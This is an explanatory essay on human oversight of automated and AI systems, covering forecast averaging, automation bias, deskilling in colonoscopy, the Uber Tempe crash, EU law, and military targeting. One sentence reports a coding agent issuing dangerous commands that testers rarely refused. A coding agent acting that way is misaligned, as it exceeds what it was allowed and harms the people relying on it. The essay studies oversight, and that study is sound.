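In forecasting, a person and a machine can be combined by simply averaging their probabilities, so neither has to judge the other. This is worth trying now because the two are about equally accurate. The forecasting site Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Their lead was 20 points in spring 2025.

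The comparison was between the two teams and did not include a mixture of them. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had tested a mixture in an older experiment, in 2024, by showing GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median forecast of a human crowd and letting them revise their own. This made the models' forecasts 17 to 28 per cent more accurate, but averaging the original human and machine forecasts worked better. Berger and colleagues likewise note that synergy is well documented when someone combines independent judgments statistically, while people who take advice from a machine have a mixed record.

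The benefit of averaging depends on how far the errors move together. Write *ρ* for the correlation between the person's errors and the machine's, which is 1 if they always err together and 0 if their errors are unrelated. If both are equally accurate, averaging multiplies the expected squared error by

(1 + *ρ*) / 2.

If two equally accurate forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging their forecasts cuts the squared error by a fifth. Professionals and bots draw on much of the same news, so their errors may well be highly correlated, but even then averaging should help most when the two are equally accurate.

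If the machine pulls ahead, the person's forecast should get less weight. Let *σ*ₚ and *σ*ₘ be the typical sizes of the person's and the machine's errors. The best mixture gives the person some positive weight only if

*ρ* < *σ*ₘ / *σ*ₚ.

When the machine's typical error is half the person's, the person helps only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.5. When it is a tenth, the correlation has to be below 0.1. An equal average becomes harmful much sooner. With a correlation of 0.5, it is worse than the machine alone once the person's typical error is about 30 per cent larger than the machine's. A site that keeps averaging the two equally because this once worked could make its forecasts worse without noticing.

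### When the person stops adding accuracy

The same thing happens when the answer is yes or no. In the table, the person's accuracy stays at 80 per cent while the machine's rises, and their errors are assumed to be independent.

| Machine alone | Disagreements the person must settle correctly to improve on it | Largest possible gain | Fewest human answers per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | More than 50% | 16 points | 6 |
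| 90% | More than 69% | 8 points | 13 |
| 95% | More than 83% | 4 points | 25 |
| 99% | More than 96% | 0.8 points | 125 |

A better machine therefore raises the standard the person has to meet and reduces the gain from meeting it. A person can stop improving the result without getting any worse, although someone who loses skill by relying on the machine will reach that point sooner. Correspondence chess seems to have reached it over about twenty years. Forecasting bots closed almost all of a 20-point gap with professionals in about a year, so the period in which a person and machine together are clearly best may be short.

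The person's average accuracy is a poor predictor of where that limit lies. In both meta-analyses and most of the medical studies, people chose between their own answer and the machine's on every case, and a person less accurate than the machine usually lowered the score. The transplant experts were also less accurate, but the algorithm set how much weight their judgments received. The fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study improved on a more accurate AI because they judged only the sentences where its confidence was lowest. A person can therefore improve the results of a machine that is more accurate than they are, provided that they have knowledge it lacks and the system uses their judgment only where that knowledge matters.

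An organisation can use its own records to check whether its staff and software together do better than the software alone. Suppose an insurer's staff overrule its software on 200 claims in a month, and later evidence shows that they were right on 90 and wrong on 110. Without the overrides, the insurer would have made 20 fewer mistakes. But suppose 50 of those claims involved handwritten documents, and the staff were right on 40 of them and on only 50 of the other 150. If the staff had overruled the software only on the handwritten claims, the insurer would have made 30 fewer mistakes than with the software alone.

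This requires someone to find out eventually who was right. An insurer may learn that from appeals and audits. But when the research assistant and its user disagree about whether a source is sound, later events may not settle it. The best check would then be the opinion of other experts, who may share the user's mistakes.

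## Whether a person inside the system can also oversee it

A company may keep a person in a system that would be more accurate without one, because it believes the person makes the system safer. On most days the machine is right and the person agrees with it. The person is there for the rare day when the machine is about to do serious harm. To prevent the harm, they have to meet five conditions:

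1. They notice that something is wrong.
2. They understand the problem well enough to know what to do.
3. They have time to act before the harm happens.
4. They have the authority and the controls to stop the machine or change its output.
5. They are willing to use them.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) groups similar requirements into four kinds: causal power over the system, epistemic access (knowing that a risk is near and which action would avert it), self-control, and fitting intentions. Someone who could stop the system but doesn't want to, perhaps because their bonus depends on speed, lacks fitting intentions.

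All five conditions have to hold at once. If each holds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the person prevents the harm only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). Strengthening one condition can't make up for the failure of another. The professional testers had full authority to refuse a coding agent's dangerous commands but refused only 13.6 per cent of them, so more authority would not have helped.

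*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that measure, formally assigning someone to oversee a system has no value unless it reduces harm.

### The ironies of automation

In 1983 Bainbridge explained why people in automated factories and cockpits often cannot meet these conditions. An engineer who considers operators unreliable automates every task a machine can do. The operators keep the tasks the engineer could not work out how to automate, and they must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

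Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. A traditional way to keep operators alert was to make them write down readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

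Taking over from an automated system requires skills that monitoring it does not exercise. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner when taking over. This loss of skill matters because operators usually take over when something unusual has gone wrong.

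The expert also lacks a current picture of the plant. Manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone answering an alarm may have only seconds. An automatic controller can make this worse by compensating for a fault until it no longer can, which hides the fault while it is still small.

Bainbridge's deepest objection is that operators cannot check the computer's decisions by making them again, because the company installed it to make better decisions than they do. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". That seems too strong, since a passenger who cannot drive can still see that the car is heading for a wall. But the objection becomes stronger as machines improve, because fewer of the remaining mistakes are that obvious.

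Bainbridge recommends that a machine shut itself down where stopping is safe, and that it fail in ways people can see. Operators can control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator. A process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the system. If a plant fails once in ten years, an operator may meet only four failures in a career, so the most reliable systems may need the most training.

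### Accepting a wrong answer

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of automation bias: errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's bad advice. Linda Skitka and colleagues measured both in 1999 with students in a simple flight simulation. Students with an automated aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to report, compared with 3 per cent for students without the aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though other instruments contradicted it.

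Experts also follow wrong advice that they think comes from AI. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with advice that supposedly came from AI, some of which was deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
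| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Differences between the images could explain some of the gap, but the gap is very large. Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the images wrong when the advice was wrong.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. According to the review, explanations do not reliably solve the problem and can increase trust in a wrong answer, much as a polished argument can mislead someone judging a model's work.

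The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. A screen that lets a person accept a suggestion with one button but makes them fill in a form to reject it therefore makes them less willing to reject it, even if they have noticed the mistake.

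Research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when the machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A more accurate machine may still be safer overall. If a machine errs in ten cases out of 100 and the person catches half the errors, five get through. If it errs in one case out of 100 and the person catches a tenth of such errors, 0.9 get through on average. But the person now prevents 0.1 errors per 100 cases instead of five, so the safety comes almost entirely from the machine.

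Kahn and colleagues tested whether military training protects people from automation bias. In 2025 they asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Each cadet gave an answer, received advice said to come from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

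The cadets changed their answers 14 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for the other group. They changed them nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, whereas hearing this made almost no difference to the others. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets trusted the advice more appropriately, and think the cadets' training may be the reason.

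A simpler explanation for at least part of the result is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. In the practice rounds, they identified 77 per cent correctly and the comparison group 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing between two answers. Someone who already knows the answer has less reason to take advice. On this reading, skill at the task gives some protection, as in the mammogram experiment. It would then matter a great deal whether people keep that skill while a machine does the task for them.

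### Doctors who had worked with AI

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the proportion of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate at four Polish centres in roughly the three months before and the three months after they introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. Once they had introduced it, the centres used the software on some days and not on others.

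| Examinations | Before the software arrived | After it arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 28.4% (226 of 795) | 22.4% (145 of 648) |
| With AI | None | 25.3% (186 of 734) |

The doctors' unaided detection rate fell by six percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.6 to 10.5. After the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31 per cent lower. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

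It is less clear that the software caused the fall. The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and the centres' work changed in the same months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed, or the doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel.

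The rate with AI, in the bottom row, is another reason for doubt. It was lower than the unaided rate before the software arrived, although that difference could be chance. If the doctors had only become worse at working unaided, the rate with AI should have matched or beaten the old rate. Different patients or more hurried doctors would lower the rates both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already worsened.

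The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after. Rates also fell the most at the centres where they were highest at the start, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends.

A lasting loss of skill within three months would be surprising in doctors with decades of practice, and a change in attention is easier to believe. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called this "skill reallocation" in a letter with the same title as the study. Doctors who expect the software to mark growths may spend less effort searching for them and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do next. Van de Sande and colleagues considered this harmless if hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating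 and called for trials.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of this kind of deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since published a prospective trial from Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with detection software. The trial measured the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

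| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. A modest loss is still possible, since the interval for the experienced doctors runs from 24 per cent lower odds to 12 per cent higher.

The two studies can both be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software by the last measurement, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore disappear once doctors stop using the software. This is limited comfort for oversight, because an overseer has to catch the machine's mistakes while it is in use.

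Randomised trials of other mental work give the worry some support. Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems*, describe trials in which people got better results while they had generative AI, but then did worse without it and gave up more often. The 61 per cent of AI users who mainly asked for solutions did worse than on their own earlier test, while the 27 per cent who asked for hints and clarification improved. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because people chose how to use the AI, though the two groups had started at the same level.

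Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors do with it and without it. Bainbridge's spell of manual control in each shift has the same purpose. If the AI works, though, doctors will miss some polyps when they examine patients without it. Going by the Norwegian figures, if less experienced doctors did a tenth of their examinations without AI, they would find a polyp in about 0.8 fewer patients per 100. That may be a reasonable sacrifice to have doctors who can cope when the software fails, but the harm falls on the patients examined on those days.

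### Running a process and checking it

A skilled person with plenty of time may still be a poor overseer because of their place in the system. Baum and Laux argue that someone whose contribution a process requires is an "actor" within it, part of how the system operates, while an overseer works from outside. When one person does both jobs, each interferes with the other.

A radiologist who must sign every report that a program drafts is both a component of the system and its overseer. Colleagues complain if the radiologist lets reports pile up, but oversight sometimes requires holding everything up. Gaube and colleagues note that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. The radiologist's own signatures also need checking, and few people are good at doubting their own decisions.

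Working with the machine can also change how a person sees the task. Baum and Laux give the example of a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care. After long use, the clinician's sense of which patients are in danger comes partly from the system's predictions. The clinician can still overrule an alert, but is less likely to recognise a kind of danger that the system misses.

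Risk scores like the one in the parole example can have a similar influence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people anchored on the score and so reproduced the model's pattern. But the influence does not always last. The same book cites research on Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and later drifted back.

Baum and Laux acknowledge a drawback to moving the overseer outside the process. Taking part keeps people engaged and familiar with the work, and the monitors Bainbridge described lost both. An outsider is more independent than the participants, who have reasons to let things pass, but the outsider may be bored and out of practice. A small clinic may also have nobody outside the process to oversee it.

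### What the two remedies would cost

When one person has to both work inside the system and oversee it, Baum and Laux propose adding other layers of oversight and designing the system to reveal disagreements.

Gaube and colleagues describe three layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects individual reports as they come in. A safety officer or developer looks for patterns over weeks, such as a fall in accuracy after a new scanner arrives. A compliance officer checks that the hospital follows the law and its contracts, and can demand that the developer retrain the model. The people in the second and third layers don't have to keep the reports moving, so they can be more critical of how the work is going.

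The upper layers are slow, though. Suppose the radiologists and their software produce 1,000 reports a day, and a senior colleague spends more than a full working day re-examining 50 of them at ten minutes each. If the error rate doubles from 1 to 2 per cent, the colleague will find about 20 mistakes instead of ten in 20 working days. It could take most of that month to be confident that something had changed, and by then about 200 additional patients would have received a wrong report. The audit protects future patients, but until it detects the change, patients depend on the radiologist handling their report.

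Adding overseers can also weaken oversight. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the checking to the other. If one careful overseer notices 60 per cent of problems, two equally careful overseers working independently notice 84 per cent. But if each relaxes and notices only 35 per cent, together they notice about 58 per cent, slightly fewer than the single careful one. Organisations that hire a second overseer therefore also need to give the two clear, separate duties.

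Revealing disagreement requires comparing the person's decision with an independent benchmark, such as the decision of a different model or a second expert. In one version, the person records a verdict before seeing the machine's. This protects their independence, but they have to do the whole job on every case, so the machine no longer saves them time. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

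A second model can check a person's answers more cheaply than a second expert can. If a person and a benchmark model each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions with 95 per cent accuracy and independent errors, they will disagree on about 95. Reviewing these at five minutes each takes about eight hours and gives the person a chance to correct 47 or 48 of their 50 mistakes. That is good value, but it depends on the errors being independent. A benchmark model trained on the same data as the main system may share its errors and fail to flag the cases that matter most.

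An organisation can also plant cases with known answers, as employers of online workers do. Airports insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage, which tests staff and gives them practice, but each test takes time away from real cases. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Staff should at least learn afterwards which failures were tests.

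### Blame without control

A person who cannot prevent an accident may still take the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, lost control. Public accounts focused much more on the pilots' errors than on how automation had shaped their skills.

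The 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a harder case. On the night of 18 March, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to monitor the car and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds:

- **5.6 seconds before impact.** The car detected Herzberg but did not recognise her as a pedestrian. It went on to classify her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and did not correctly predict her path.
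- **1.2 seconds.** The software recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting in such cases, to avoid braking for false alarms.
- **0.2 seconds.** The car sounded an alert and began to slow down.
- **Impact.** The car hit Herzberg at about 39 miles an hour.

A warning of 0.2 seconds was too short for anyone to use. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, and a few months earlier it had cut the staff in each car from two to one. Vasquez had the authority to brake at any time, but the design relied on the operator watching continuously during long, uneventful drives, which Bainbridge had described as humanly impossible 35 years before.

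Yet the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It determined that the probable cause was Vasquez looking at her phone instead of the road. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, finding that the company supervised operators poorly and did too little to keep them from becoming complacent. Vasquez's lawyers disputed that she had been watching a television programme and said she had been looking at work messages.

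The courts divided responsibility less evenly than the investigators did. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber as a company, but in 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

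Elish's idea fits this outcome but not every detail of the crash. Vasquez failed at a task she could have performed that night. Uber gave her that task even though people predictably fail at it, and removed the colleague and the automatic braking that might have compensated for her failure. Only Vasquez's failure led to a criminal conviction. A company that expects its operator to carry the legal risk has less reason to pay for a second operator.

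### Two European laws

European law has two main provisions on human involvement in automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to face decisions, such as a loan refusal, that are based "solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, usually with a right to ask for human intervention. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them.

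| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Did automated processing alone produce the decision? | Can people effectively oversee the system while it is in use? |
| The person's part | Meaningful involvement in the decision, or review when someone asks for it | Understanding the system's limits, watching for automation bias, interpreting outputs, overriding them and stopping the system |
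| Applies from | 25 May 2018 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

Baum and Laux think Article 14 of the EU AI Act may protect people better than Article 22 of the GDPR. Read literally, Article 22 allows a process to comply by requiring a person's approval, even if that person approves everything. Article 14 concerns whether the overseer is prepared and able to intervene.

Regulators and courts have narrowed this difference by reading Article 22 strictly. Under guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities revised in 2018, a company cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated drivers its software flagged for suspected fraud. Uber said that staff had reviewed the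 cases, but the court found their part little more than symbolic. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A bank employee who merely passes the score on therefore does not take the decision outside Article 22.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, Article 14 also generally requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. These people approve matches within the process rather than monitor it from outside, so the Act's idea of oversight is broader than Baum and Laux's. Baum and Laux say they are proposing clearer terms, not interpreting the Act's.

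The Act covers several of the five conditions. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But neither Article 14 nor Article 22 limits how many cases one person may handle in an hour, so a company could give a well-trained overseer full authority but only ten seconds per case.

The EU had planned to apply these duties, along with most of its other rules for high-risk systems, from August 2026. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amendment had postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Until then, Article 22 remains the main general rule in force.

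By the time Article 14 applies, its model of oversight may fit fewer systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that the usual models of oversight assume a classifier whose output goes to a person. An AI agent may take hundreds of actions before producing anything that looks like a decision, and asking a person to approve each one leads to the rubber-stamping both laws are meant to prevent.

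### Approving military targets

The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, where the same questions arise with higher stakes. The United States used its Maven system, a set of AI tools for finding and managing targets, in the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Palantir, an American software company, supplies it. In November Newsweek reported, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that Maven had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. The public record on that strike, as of late November, was as follows:

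| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The strike killed about 120 children | Established |
| Outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI led to it | Alleged in press reports that cite US officials; the Pentagon had not released its findings |
| Palantir's software was at fault | Unproven; Palantir says there is no evidence of it |
| Anthropic's model Claude played a part | Unknown; Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time |

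Outlook India included Palantir's response in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision on strikes and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in this strike.

Even if a human made the final decision, that would not show that anyone could have prevented the mistake. Each allegation points to a different condition. If the record of the building was out of date, the approver may have misunderstood the situation however carefully they read it. If someone ignored a warning, a person had noticed the danger but lacked the authority or the will to stop the strike. If people relied too much on AI, they skipped a check they could have made. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders cannot tell which of these happened, if any.

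A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but that pace alone proves little, because many people can work at once and planners may have chosen some targets long before the war. Early planning is also risky, because a building's use can change before the strike. An error of this kind can happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, and the US government blamed outdated maps and databases.

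Maven reduces the number of people who look at each target. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit used it with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting group that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. If the software now makes checks that the other staff used to make, those checks depend on the quality of its data.

An overseer has to know when to trust the machine as well as when to stop it, because relying more on human judgment is not always safer. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

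American policy requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A system that recommends targets to an officer easily meets this requirement, even if the officer knows little about the targets. A more specific political declaration on military AI, endorsed by nearly 60 countries as of October 2024, urges states to train personnel to understand the limits of these systems and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

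The United States and China may also have reached an understanding about human control of AI when their presidents discussed the technology in Shenzhen in November 2026. China's account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. In 2024 the two countries had publicly affirmed a narrower principle, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

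As reported, the new understanding would be easy to satisfy and hard to verify. It does not specify whether a person must approve each strike or only be able to stop one, or what that person has to know. Either country could produce a log with an officer's name beside every target. An inspector would need records of what was on the screen, how long the officer had to look at it and how often anyone refused to determine whether the officer had a real chance to refuse. Neither military is likely to share those records with the other.
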